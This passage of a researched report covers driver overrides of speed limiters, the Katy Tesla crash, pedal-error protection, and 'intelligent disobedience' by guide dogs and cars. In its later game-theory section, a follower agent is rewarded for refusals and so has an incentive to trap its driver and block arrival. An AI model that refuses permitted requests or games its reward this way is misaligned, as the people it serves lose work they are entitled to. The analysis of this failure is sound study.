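Drivers overrode the limiter for about 9% of the distance they drove, and most often on 70 mph roads, which are mainly motorways and dual carriageways. Lai and colleagues suggest that drivers considered speeding acceptable on these roads but not in towns. The researchers were still concerned that drivers overrode the limiter for 8% of the distance on 30 mph roads, where drivers are more likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists.

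The researchers concluded that drivers who most needed the limiter tended to use it least. Men and younger drivers sped more than women and older drivers, and overrode the limiter more on both 30 and 70 mph roads.

The results are less consistent for people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed. The study classed drivers as "intenders" if they scored above the median on a questionnaire. On 70 mph roads, intenders overrode the limiter for 20.1% of the distance, against 11.8% for the others. On 30 mph roads, they overrode it slightly less than the others, at 7.8% against 8.4%. Stated intentions explained only 11% of the variation in how much people sped.

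The limiter seems to have reduced speeding about equally among drivers who intended to speed and those who did not, even though the first group overrode it much more on fast roads.

However, the sample probably left out many of the worst drivers, because the researchers turned away anyone with a conviction for an offence such as drink-driving and anyone who had been in more than two accidents in three years. People who habitually drive at twice the limit might override a limiter far more often.

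Drivers also overrode the limiter more often as they gained experience, and Lai and colleagues could not find a point where overriding levelled off. A trial of a few weeks would therefore probably make an overridable limiter look more effective than it would be after a year.

Disliking a limiter did not always lead to overriding it. In a separate nine-week trial, a single delivery driver used a lorry with a similar system. He thought it made driving more stressful and less safe, and would not have wanted one even if its use were voluntary. Still, he sped less while it was on. He overrode it relatively often on 30 mph roads, but never on 40 mph roads and only once on 50 mph roads.

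### The Swedish trials

Sweden ran a much larger programme from 1999 to 2002 in Borlänge, Lidköping, Lund and Umeå. *Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA)*, a summary of the results, reports that the programme used several thousand vehicles and received 75 million kronor from the national road administration. Most of the vehicles were in Umeå, where the device only warned the driver.

The Lund trial is more relevant to shared control because the accelerator pushed back. *The effects of Large Scale use of active accelerator pedal* (Várhelyi, Hjälmdahl and colleagues, 2002) describes 284 vehicles that used this system for 5 to 11 months. Drivers could not switch it off inside the city, but they could exceed the limit by pressing harder. As with a haptic steering wheel, they could feel the resistance and overpower it.

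Data loggers in the cars showed that drivers kept to the limits better. Hjälmdahl, Almqvist and Várhelyi (2002), in *Speed Regulation by In-Car Active Accelerator Pedal*, compared speeds in a month before the pedal was activated with speeds in months after short and long use, and found significant reductions. Hjälmdahl (2004), in *In-vehicle speed adaptation*, also found that speeds varied significantly less. Drivers believed their journeys took longer, but the logged data did not support this.

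The drivers reported overriding the system more towards the end of the trial, as in the UK. Young drivers and those who had disliked the idea from the start reported doing so most. Várhelyi and colleagues relied on drivers' own reports, so this is weaker evidence than the UK logs. Most of the sample also liked the idea initially, with 198 positive and 41 negative among the 278 drivers whose initial attitude the researchers recorded.

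Even so, over time drivers wanted more to switch the system off and felt more controlled by it. Unreliable equipment may explain some of this, since 47% of drivers had to take the car to a workshop after a breakdown. Those who had no technical problems did not find the system frustrating.

Older studies elsewhere also found lower speeds. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, reviewed simulator and road studies and put the average reduction at about 2 to 7 km/h.

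A more recent trial in the Swedish town of Enköping capped the top speed of about a hundred vehicles, mainly city buses and lorries, inside a virtual boundary in 2024. *Successful results in trials with geofencing in Enköping* (2024), from the research institute VTI, reports that acceptance among drivers was broad and that the technology more or less worked. The trial had no noticeable effect on traffic in general, perhaps because so few vehicles took part. Professional drivers on set routes also have less reason to speed than someone late for work in their own car.

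### How many crashes a limiter might prevent

The UK trials were too small to compare crash rates, so Carsten and colleagues used models to predict the effect on crashes. They took the speed changes from the car trials and applied formulas from other studies that link speed to crash risk and severity. The table shows their predictions for two possible futures, compared with having no limiters.

| Predicted by the model | Buyers choose | Government requires |
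|---|---|---|
| Reduction in fatal crashes, 2010–2070 | 10% | 26% |
| Reduction in fatal crashes in 2070 | 16% | 42% |
| Benefits divided by costs | 1.9 | 3.2 |

In the first future, people buy limiters if they want them, and many of the early ones only give warnings. In the second, the government requires limiters that drivers can override, then removes the override in 2045.

The gap between the columns does not show how much of the benefit comes from removing the override, because the second future also has many more cars with limiters. In that future, the model assumes that older vehicles are fitted with limiters by 2045, the same year the override is removed, and that every vehicle then obeys the limit completely.

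### The rules in late 2026

EU law requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance that the driver can override. The requirement, in Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The system must warn drivers when they exceed the limit, but must not prevent them from doing so. Drivers must be able to switch it off, and it must come back on the next time they start the car.

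Manufacturers can meet the requirement with a sound or vibration, a pedal that pushes back, or automatic control of the speed, so a car that only beeps is legal. The Leeds researchers had wanted more than this. In *Science behind ISA*, Carsten (2016) called for an overridable system that assists the driver, like the ones in the UK and Lund cars. The trials of those systems provide little evidence of how well a beep works.

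The rules could become stricter. Hughes (2026) reports in *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* that the EU could introduce satellite-controlled speed limits as early as 2030.

Several US states have instead chosen firm limits for a small group of offenders. Virginia was the first to put such a law into effect, and about 100 drivers there have received a limiter after a reckless driving conviction (Hurd, 2026, *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*). A judge there can order one for a driver caught at 100 mph (Carscoops, 2026, *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?*).

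The Virginia device stops the car from accelerating past the limit, but can't brake or turn off the engine. The driver can exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time they start the car. Offenders must install it in every car they have permission to drive, and can go to jail for tampering with it. Given the choice, they tend to prefer the limiter to a licence that only lets them commute.

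Washington State, New Mexico, Georgia, Illinois and Maryland are introducing similar programmes, and New York City is setting up its own. Illinois adopted its law in June 2026. Miletich reports in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers* that it requires a limiter after two offences in a year. Hurd counts ten more states where legislators introduced bills in 2026. Michigan legislators were still drafting a bill in November, the Daily Press reports in *Tougher speeding law is in development* (2026).

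British road safety campaigners have also suggested limiters for repeat offenders. Jervis (2026) notes in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* that more than 270,000 people were caught exceeding 40 mph in 30 mph zones in a year.

### Should the driver be able to override?

The argument for a mandatory limit is that the groups who speed most also override most often, and that overriding increases with experience. The practical objections are that the data can contain errors, that drivers sometimes need more speed, and that irritation can lead people to switch the systems off.

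Some users in Virginia already report that the device places the car on the wrong road. Hurd gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit beside a street with a 35 mph limit. If the device applied the street's limit on the highway, the car would lose power among much faster traffic. The override would not help much, because it would allow only 40 mph, and only for half a minute. A driver in the UK trial could have pressed the red button and carried on normally.

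Better maps and cameras would reduce these errors. A limiter could also stop limiting speed when it can't identify the road, for example because trees or a tunnel block the satellite signal. But it may not detect that it has matched the car to the wrong road.

Carsten and colleagues tested whether drivers need extra speed to overtake by having 26 people try to pass slower cars on a simulated rural road. The voluntary limiter did not change the number of overtakes, because drivers overrode it. With the mandatory limiter, they made almost half as many attempts, and successful overtakes fell by 59%. Those who did overtake were more likely to run out of room where the extra lane ended, and some cut in more sharply.

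Suppose a driver has to gain 60 metres on a lorry travelling at 50 mph to pass it safely. That takes about 27 seconds at 55 mph and about 13 seconds at 60 mph. If the limit were 55 mph, Virginia's extra 5 mph would therefore halve the time spent in the wrong lane, but the driver would have to start the override at the right moment.

Carsten and colleagues point out that fewer overtakes would be good for safety, since overtaking is risky. That is fair, and drivers might also learn to leave more room after a few weeks with a mandatory limiter. The experiment can't show whether the overtakes drivers gave up would have caused more harm than the worse ones they still made.

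The road trials do not show how often drivers need to accelerate out of danger. The UK cars recorded where drivers overrode the limiter but not why, so the data cannot distinguish a driver escaping a collision from one who was running late. In questionnaires, the drivers said they felt safer with the limiter in most situations, but less safe when overtaking or in fast traffic.

Drivers' irritation is a stronger argument against badly designed limiters than against limiters in general. In *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026), Matthew Avery of the car safety organisation Euro NCAP calls driver assistance critical but flawed. Under the EU rule, a driver who switches off a beeping system loses its help for the rest of the journey, whereas in the UK cars, a driver who overrode the limiter to overtake got it back as soon as the speed dropped below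 the limit. The 9% figure for overriding therefore can't be used to predict how often drivers will switch off the systems now on sale.

Most of the UK drivers supported compulsion despite these complaints. After using the limiter, 62% approved of requiring one in all new cars, and 56% approved of making everyone use it. But they had only used a limiter they could override, and might have answered differently after a week with the mandatory version.

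For most drivers, the evidence favours an override that expires automatically. It kept much of the reduction in high speeds, while letting people overtake normally and override the limiter when its map was wrong. Stricter limits are easier to justify for people with repeated convictions, especially if the alternative is losing their licence. The hundred drivers in Virginia are too few to show whether the devices prevent crashes, and the location errors need fixing before many more people depend on the devices.

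The choice of override control also matters, because a driver could override the UK or Lund limiter by pressing the accelerator by mistake.

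## When the accelerator overrides the automation: the Katy crash and protection against pedal error

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a woman inside. The car's driver-assistance system was on, and the driver had pushed the accelerator to the floor. In this car, as with the UK and Lund speed limiters, pressing the accelerator overrides the automation. This happens even when the driver makes a pedal error, which means pressing the accelerator when they meant to brake.

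In the Katy crash, the driver's extreme accelerator input overrode the automation. Nobody has established that this was a pedal error, but carmakers already fit systems that are meant to stop some inputs of this kind.

### What investigators have established

The most reliable account is *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary page that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released on 15 July. A 44-year-old man was driving alone along Rose Hollow Lane at about 8:03 pm. He had switched on Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The street has one lane each way and a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit, and it ends at a junction where drivers must turn right.

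Security camera footage shows the car going straight through the junction. It left the road, crossed part of a driveway and hit the house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). Data from the car show that before the crash the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100%. Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room, died. The driver had minor injuries. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still light.

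By the time the car reached the junction, nobody could have steered it round the corner. If the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of about 8 metres per second squared, the tightest bend a car can take at 70 mph has a radius of about 120 metres, and a street corner is many times tighter. Stopping from 70 mph would have taken 82 metres at 6 metres per second squared, the braking rate in the earlier example of the stopped lorry, compared with 15 metres from 30 mph. Any chance of preventing the crash came several seconds earlier, while the car was gaining speed.

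The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It says it is still investigating all aspects of the crash and intends to issue safety recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has opened its own inquiry. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) counts the inquiry among 46 special crash investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance and self-driving technology in ten years. Neither agency appears to have published a finding of cause by early December.

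### What the driver, Tesla and the press have said

TechSpot, citing the arrest affidavit, reports that the driver told officials and paramedics he was working for the delivery company DoorDash with FSD on and "passed out" while changing the music on the touchscreen. The affidavit also says that tests found no alcohol or drugs and that the car recorded no braking in the minute before the crash. It says he had pressed the accelerator several times in the neighbourhood, taking the car above the speed FSD would have chosen. According to court documents cited in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he overrode FSD seconds before the crash.

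Tesla gave its version on 22 June. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* quotes a post by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, who wrote that the car reached 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the impact. The NTSB's page also reports that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, and it gives roughly the same speed, but it doesn't mention the pedal after the impact.

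ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) reported that Avila's family sued Tesla and the driver within days. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reported that the charging document cites internet searches about FSD being too timid, made in the weeks before the crash. In July the local news site Covering Katy gave the driver's next court date as 10 August, and the case does not seem to have reached a verdict since.

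This evidence doesn't establish why the driver pressed the accelerator. The earlier presses suggest that he knew he could make the car go faster than the speed FSD had set, but not that he meant to do so at the end of the street. The searches show at most what he thought of the software some weeks before. A driver whose foot stays on the accelerator after a crash could be unconscious, or could still think the pedal is the brake. The pedal sensor measures position, so its reading would be the same in either case.

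Four days after the crash, Electrek (2026) suggested that FSD may have done something unexpected near the turn. The driver, whose feet were not over the pedals because the car was driving, may then have hit the accelerator instead of the brake and kept pressing in panic. Electrek argues that, if so, the override does not exonerate Tesla, because Level 2 systems make this kind of failure more likely. The mechanism is plausible in general, since a driver who has been resting both feet has to find the brake before pressing it. But nobody has published evidence that this driver was trying to brake, and his own account doesn't mention trying to intervene.

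Some of the July coverage claimed more than the investigators did. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* says the NTSB concluded that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash, but the NTSB did not say that. The headline on Condon's report says a human was steering the car, though the NTSB's finding is about the accelerator. Covering Katy was more careful, noting that the NTSB had presented evidence but had not determined the cause.

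### What the accelerator switches off

Engadget also wrote that the acceleration disabled FSD. The NTSB's page says that the driver had FSD engaged at the time of the crash and overrode it. Both can be true if pressing the accelerator overrides only part of the system, and Tesla's documentation supports that reading.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists three ways for a driver to disengage FSD: pressing the brake, pressing the right scroll button on the steering wheel, or turning the wheel with some force. Pressing the accelerator is not on the list. A different part of the chapter describes it as the way to increase speed manually and warns of the risks of doing so "while Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is active", which implies that pressing the accelerator does not switch the system off. The Model S version of the chapter also leaves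 the accelerator off its list.

Pressing the accelerator suspends the software's control of speed, but the software keeps steering. This division is odd because the software has to follow a path at a speed the driver sets. The manual says that the car may not brake for obstacles, may not hold its lane in curves or turns, and may ignore traffic controls and people who have right of way. It also lists "excessive speeding" as a risk.

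Tesla is partly responsible for the confusion in the press. One note in the Model 3 chapter uses "overriding" and "canceling" interchangeably, while the accelerator warning uses "overriding" to mean taking over only the speed. Tesla also says that features vary by region and software version, so the manual is not proof of what the car in Katy did. The NTSB has not said whether FSD was still steering in the last seconds.

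Tesla's simpler cruise control works much the same way. If the driver holds the accelerator down for at least ten seconds, the car displays a message that cruise control will not brake, according to *APP_w216_driverOverriding*, a page from Tessie, an app for Tesla owners. Tessie classes the alert as common, so many people evidently press the accelerator with the automation on, and the great majority of them don't crash.

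### Why the driver prevails at Level 2

A Level 2 driver is fully responsible for driving, which would be unreasonable if they could not correct the car. Drivers can also use the accelerator to fix some of the software's mistakes. Tesla warns that FSD may occasionally fail to set off again after a stop sign or traffic light, and tells drivers they can help by pressing the accelerator lightly. On a motorway, a car that brakes for a shadow puts the people behind it at risk, and the driver can correct it fastest by pressing the accelerator.

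This reasoning assumes that the driver is awake, has looked at the road and is pressing the pedal they mean to press. All of that is likely when someone presses gently at a green light, but much less likely when someone presses to the floor on a 30 mph street with a house at the end of it. As Tesla documents it, though, the rule lets the driver control the speed in both cases.

The rule is also easier to defend for the brake than for the accelerator, and a good case for letting the brake always override the automation doesn't justify doing the same with the accelerator. If a driver brakes by mistake, the car slows down, which is usually harmless unless someone is following too closely. Pressing the accelerator by mistake adds energy, and adds more the longer the mistake lasts. Going from 30 to 70 mph multiplies the energy of an impact by more than five.

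A manufacturer can also limit how a Level 2 car responds when the driver fully presses the accelerator. The person in the front room had no say in how the driver and the car shared control.

### How a car can catch a pressed accelerator

Systems that protect against pedal error assume instead that some accelerator presses are so unlikely to be deliberate that the car should not obey them. EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, a guide for electric car owners, describes systems that may warn the driver, reduce or cut the power, apply the brakes, and hold the car still once it has stopped.

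The difficult part is deciding which presses to disbelieve. A simple rule could require four things at once:

d < d₀, v < v₀, p > p₀ and dp/dt > r₀

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path, v is the car's speed, p is how far the pedal is pressed, and dp/dt is how fast the pedal is moving. The other four symbols are thresholds that the manufacturer chooses. This is an illustration, and actual products may use fewer conditions or combine them differently.

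Each condition prevents the system from interfering with normal driving. Without the obstacle condition, the car would cut the power whenever someone pulled away briskly from traffic lights. The speed condition allows drivers to accelerate when overtaking, and the depth condition allows them to creep up to a wall in a car park. The last condition helps on a steep ramp, where a driver may need a lot of accelerator close to an obstacle but will usually press the pedal gradually, whereas a driver who thinks they are braking in an emergency stamps on it.

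Suppose a car is standing 2 metres from a shop window and the driver stamps on the accelerator. If the car accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, it will hit the window after one second, at 14 km/h. If the system instead cuts the power and applies the brakes after 0.3 seconds, the car will have moved 18 centimetres and reached about 4 km/h. It will stop within another 12 centimetres if the brakes slow it at 6 metres per second squared.

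The same approach is harder to use at higher speeds. A car doing 50 km/h covers 2 metres in about 0.14 seconds, so the system would have to look much further ahead. Many of the things 50 metres in front of a car are about to move, or the driver is about to steer round them. The system would have to predict the car's path, and if it predicted wrongly, it could cut the power while the driver was overtaking.

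Tesla's version, Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, handles the easier cases. According to *Collision Avoidance Assist*, another chapter of the Model 3 manual, it works only when the car is stopped or moving at less than 16 km/h, is in Drive or Reverse, and detects an object in its immediate path. It then reduces the motor's torque and sometimes brakes. In the manual's example, a driver presses the accelerator hard in front of a closed garage door, and the car still hits the door but perhaps does less damage.

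At higher speeds the car relies on Automatic Emergency Braking, which works from about 5 to 200 km/h. The driver can stop it by turning the wheel sharply, by pressing and releasing the brake, or by accelerating hard while the car is braking. The first two are reasonable signs that the driver is alert and has a plan. But a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake and feels that the car is not stopping fast enough also accelerates hard.

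The manual covers a driver who accelerates hard after automatic braking has begun, but it does not explain what the car does if the accelerator is already fully pressed when the danger appears.

Drivers need a way to override the system, because its sensors can be wrong. The only override described in the manual for Obstacle-Aware Acceleration is a touchscreen setting that turns the feature off. A panicking driver won't change it by mistake, but it is too slow to use in a hurry. Pressing the accelerator harder should not count as an override, because a driver who mistakes it for the brake would do the same. A button on the steering wheel, like the one in the UK speed limiter, would be better, since drivers won't confuse it with the brake pedal. Another possibility is to have the driver release the accelerator and press it again, though a driver pumping what they think is the brake would also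 trigger the override.

### Rules and field evidence

An international standard, United Nations Regulation No. 175 on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error, came into force on 23 June 2025 and has 59 parties, according to the UN treaty record. It sets out how authorities approve cars with such a system. It does not apply in the United States, which has its own vehicle safety standards.

The regulation covers obstacles in front of and behind the car. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* links the regulation to Asian and European data suggesting that pedal errors are more common among older people. Older drivers in Japan confuse the pedals eight times as often as younger ones.

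The rules focus on the same situations as Tesla's feature. EVKX distinguishes pedal-error control, which deals with abnormal acceleration from low speed, from emergency braking on the road. It notes that the two may share sensors and brakes but have different triggers. In a test method published by BSI, the British standards body, the car accelerates from a standstill in a straight line towards another car. This is a sensible starting point because a test needs to be repeatable and obstacles are most often right in front of the bumper during parking.

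Amendments in 2025 extended the rules to more cases of sudden acceleration, according to EVKX. A separate group is working on a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* lists a meeting in May 2026, with research coordination still on the agenda.

There is little evidence of how many crashes these systems prevent. The best-known figure comes from Tesla. In 2022 Elluswamy told a conference workshop that the company's software was preventing about 40 crashes a day in which drivers had hit the accelerator by mistake, according to Crider's *Tesla Autopilot prevents ~40 crashes per day caused by SUA* (sudden unintended acceleration). In one of his videos, the car stopped short of a shopfront and a pedestrian. In another, the software did not stop a driver who changed gear and reversed at full speed into a garage.

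Tesla's claim of forty prevented crashes a day, or about 14,600 a year, is four years old. Crider doesn't explain how Tesla decided that a crash would otherwise have happened, how many cars were involved or how often the software cut the power unnecessarily. Some of those drivers might have realised their mistake and braked in time. The claim also fits poorly with Tesla's statement in the current manual that Obstacle-Aware Acceleration is meant to reduce the severity of an impact, not to avoid one. The videos are decent evidence that the software can catch a pedal error, but a reliable rate would require comparing crashes in similar cars with and without it.

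### A car that takes over from the driver

In September 2026, Tesla announced a feature that can start FSD while a person is driving. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reported the announcement on 4 September. The feature is called Automatic Collision Evasion, and Tesla has given three triggers for it:

- A frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not avoid it.
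- The driver is not paying enough attention, for example because they are reaching towards the back seat.
- The driver may have switched FSD off by accident.

Once active, the software can steer, brake and accelerate to avoid the hazard, and then goes on driving.

Tesla's release notes are inconsistent about the first trigger. *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie*, a forum post by eastexsteve (2026), copies the note for version 2026.27.5, which includes all three triggers. The note for the next version, in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), mentions only inattention and accidental disengagement. The reason for the difference is unclear. The difference matters because only the first trigger makes the feature a defence against a crash already under way.

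Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla* reports that the feature also works only on divided highways, at speeds below 85 mph (137 km/h), with working steering and no pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The last condition is sensible, since swerving to avoid a minor collision could otherwise kill a cyclist.

According to Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026), the accelerator has no effect once the car begins to swerve to avoid a collision during manual driving. Braking adds to the deceleration without cancelling the manoeuvre, and only forceful steering against the car cancels it. This reverses Tesla's rule for when the driver has chosen FSD, which lets the driver override the system with the accelerator.

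This makes some sense, because a driver's pedal inputs just before a crash are a poor indication of what they want, but so are their steering inputs. A Tesla driver who sees no danger may resist the wheel's movement, as many drivers did in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, and that is the only input that cancels the evasive maneuver.

But a driver is right to resist when the car is wrong. Suppose a driver needs such a swerve once in 5 million kilometres, and the software swerves without cause once in a million. Five out of six swerves would then be mistakes, even though mistakes would be very rare. These numbers are invented, because Tesla has not published real ones. Electrek has documented the same generation of the software steering towards a ditch for no apparent reason. In Tesla's favour, Notebookcheck reports that in July regulators closed a long investigation into unnecessary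 braking, after complaints had fallen to a handful.

When Tesla announced the feature, it did not say whether drivers could turn it off or how the software decides that steering is safer than braking. AutoScout24 concludes that nobody can reliably measure the safety effect until independent data exist, which seems right.

### Whether any of this covers a crash like Katy

| Protection | When it works | What a full press on the accelerator does | Katy |
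|---|---|---|---|
| FSD's own speed control | While FSD is on | Overrides it | The driver overrode it |
| Automatic Emergency Braking | About 5 to 200 km/h | Stops the braking, if the press comes during it | Speed within range, but effect of a pedal already down unclear |
| Obstacle-Aware Acceleration | Below 16 km/h | Produces less power than usual | Car going too fast |
| Pedal-error control in the standard test | From a standstill | Produces less power, or none | Car going too fast |
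| Automatic Collision Evasion | Manual driving on divided roads, below 85 mph | Nothing | Not yet released, and the street was undivided |

In principle, emergency braking was the feature that came closest to preventing the crash. The NTSB has not said whether it activated, or whether the car recognised the house as an obstacle. Even at full force, braking in the last second would only have softened the impact, because a car travelling at 70 mph needs more distance to stop.

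An earlier response could have done far more. Nobody has published how the car's speed rose, but suppose it was doing 30 mph when the driver floored the accelerator, and then accelerated at 4 metres per second squared. It would have reached 70 mph after about 4.5 seconds and 100 metres. After one second it would have been doing 39 mph, and if it had cut the power and braked then, it could have stopped in another 25 metres.

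To respond that early, the car would need a reason other than an obstacle just in front of it. One option is to let the accelerator raise the speed only as far as the car can still stop in the space ahead, which is what MIT's planner does in effect:

v_max = √(2·a·d)

With braking of a = 6 metres per second squared, the limit would be 55 mph at 50 metres from the end of the road, 39 mph at 25 metres and about 25 mph at 10 metres. That is still very fast for a residential street, but the car would stop before the road ended. A speed limiter that ignored the accelerator would have been even simpler, since it would have held the car to 30 mph without needing to detect the house.

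FSD is supposed to follow a route and make turns, so the software presumably had the junction in its plan when the driver took control of the speed. It could use that plan to limit the pedal, but it would have to be right about where the road ends, and a mistake on a motorway could leave a driver without power in fast traffic. A button on the steering wheel would let the driver override the limit.

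Such a car would protect a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal or lost consciousness. A driver who wanted to go faster could press the button as well. Investigators have not established why the accelerator went down in Katy, so nobody can yet tell whether this design would have saved Martha Avila.

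## Refusing a command and still serving its purpose: the guide-dog model

A car that ignores a dangerous press of the accelerator may prevent a crash, but the driver still needs to reach their destination. Guide dogs show how a helper can refuse a command and still do what the person needs. If a blind handler tells the dog to cross while a car is coming, the dog stays where it is, even if the handler says "hop up", the usual command for a dog that has stalled. It takes the handler across when the road is clear, or leads them to another crossing.

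This behaviour is known as intelligent disobedience. The handler decides where they are going, but the dog has the final say on whether to step into the road. *Dog Beats Robot in Consumer Tests* (Kuusisto, 2013) describes a less dramatic refusal, in which a dog stops at a gap that it could fit through but its handler could not, and looks for another way.

For *Towards Robotic Companions* (2024), researchers interviewed and observed 23 handlers and five trainers to find out what a robot guide dog should do. The handlers did not want a self-driving robot because they plan the route themselves, according to University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Robot Guide Dogs* (2024).

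### Five steps to a refusal

Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, listed what a robot would need to do to disobey as intelligently as a guide dog. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, presents the list as five steps for artificial agents in general:

1. Global objectives: the agent has standing goals, such as keeping the person safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what the person wants at the moment.
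3. Plan recognition: it infers how the person means to get it.
4. Consistency check: it checks whether that plan fits both the local and the global objectives.
5. Mediation: if there is a conflict, it proposes another plan, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

Checking the whole plan matters because a safe command can be part of an unsafe plan. In Mirsky's example, a handler asks a guide robot to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that the handler can't safely use. The robot could suggest a different route straight away. Mirsky distinguishes checking the plan from earlier work on command rejection, which concerns whether a robot should carry out a single command.

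The same thing can happen on a motorway. Suppose a driver doing 100 km/h wants to pass a lorry doing 80, and the driver's exit is 400 metres ahead. The next lane is empty, so moving into it is safe. But gaining 60 metres on the lorry takes about 11 seconds and 300 metres of road, which leaves 100 metres to cut back in and slow down for the exit. A car that had the driver's route could suggest staying behind the lorry.

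### Declining an overtake into an occupied lane

Suppose the driver steers left to pass the lorry while another car is alongside. The Trento co-driver refused a similar request in its fifth simulated drive without giving a reason. A car that followed Mirsky's steps could do more than refuse.

The car's global objective is to avoid harming anyone, including the people in the other car. The driver's local objective is probably to get past the lorry, since they are signalling left and closing on a slower vehicle. The driver's plan to move over now is unsafe, but getting past the lorry is not, so the car only has to refuse to move over now.

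The car stays in its lane, slows to keep its distance from the lorry, and gives a short message such as "Car on your left. I can move over when it has passed." If the other car is 10 km/h faster and must gain 30 metres to make room, the driver waits about 11 seconds. If the driver straightens the wheel in the meantime, the car cancels the request. If the driver was heading for an exit on the left and the lane stays full, the car can offer a route from the next exit.

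All of this depends on the car recognising the driver's aim correctly. A driver steering left to avoid a ladder in the road can't wait 11 seconds. There may also be no time for a conversation. Mirsky and Stone mention a car that brakes just before a collision while the driver is still pressing the accelerator. It would have to act first and explain afterwards.

### A game between a leader and a follower

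*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the relationship between handler and dog as a mathematical game. The leader, such as a handler or driver, proposes an action. The follower, such as a dog or car, either obeys, and the action happens, or disobeys, and nothing changes.

Each action reaches the goal, causes harm or does neither. The leader knows which actions reach the goal but can't tell the harmful ones from the neutral ones. The follower can tell all three apart. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

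The table gives the points for each outcome, with the driver's first and the car's second.

| The driver asks for an action that | Car obeys | Car refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | +1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Causes harm | −1, −1 | 0, +1 |
| Does neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

If the game lasts one step, the car scores highest by refusing harmful requests and obeying all others. According to one sentence in the paper, the follower (here, the car) also refuses neutral requests, but that contradicts the payoffs and the formula next to it. The driver's best strategy is to request an action that reaches the goal, if any action does.

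Suppose a driver picks at random between a harmless road and a harmful one, not knowing which is which. The driver scores −0.5 on average in a car that always obeys and 0 in a car that refuses harmful requests, so the refusals help even an uninformed driver.

The car gets no reward for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky see this as an advantage, because designers can build a follower that handles only safety and doesn't need to know where the leader is going. Over several steps, however, the lack of that reward can give the car an incentive to keep the driver from arriving.

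### Safety traps

Suppose a driver is two junctions from a car park. Going straight on leads to the second junction, where one turn reaches the car park. Going left leads into a loop of one-way streets whose only exit is a flooded underpass. Both choices at the first junction are neutral, since neither immediately reaches the car park or causes harm.

Once in the loop, the driver can go round again or ask for the underpass. The car always refuses the underpass and scores a point for each refusal. After ten requests, the car has 10 points and the driver has none. If they had gone straight on, the driver would have scored 1 and the car 0.

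Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap. Formally, it is a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set. A car that keeps avoiding harm therefore stays in the trap and never gets the driver to the destination.

The car could even gain by refusing to go straight on. It would lose 1 point for refusing, but if the driver then went left and asked for the underpass twice, the car would be 1 point ahead. Hornig and Mirsky count future points at full value, but counting the points at each step 10% less than those at the step before would not remove the incentive, because refusing and ending up in the loop would still be worth about 7 points in the long run.

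The driver can counter this by repeatedly asking to go straight on. The car loses a point for each refusal and gains nothing, so it does better to obey. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that if the goal is reachable from the start, the driver and car will reach it in a finite number of steps when both play optimally.

A driver can therefore get their way by persisting with a safe request but not with a harmful one, because the car gains a point each time it refuses the underpass. By contrast, a driver could trigger the direct-control mode proposed for the Trento co-driver by persisting with either kind of request.

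But the driver has to know that straight on is the right way. Someone new to the area might try left after one refusal. Designers could avoid relying on the driver's persistence by changing how the car scores points. If the car scored 1 for arriving and earned a point only the first time it refused the underpass, going straight on would be worth 1, and refusing to go straight on in order to end up in the loop would be worth 0.

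Hornig and Mirsky also warn that a trap is dangerous if the follower makes mistakes. If a car had a 1% chance of wrongly obeying each harmful request, independently each time, a driver who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of being obeyed at least once.

The game is theoretical. Hornig and Mirsky also turned it into a small computational testbed where software can learn by trial and error, but they report no training results and no trials with people or vehicles.

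Their assumptions also leave out much of what makes driving difficult. They assume that nothing changes while the follower refuses, so an occupied lane would stay occupied and waiting would never help. They also assume that the follower always knows which actions are harmful, whereas a car may misjudge an action that the driver has judged correctly.

### How drivers react when the car refuses

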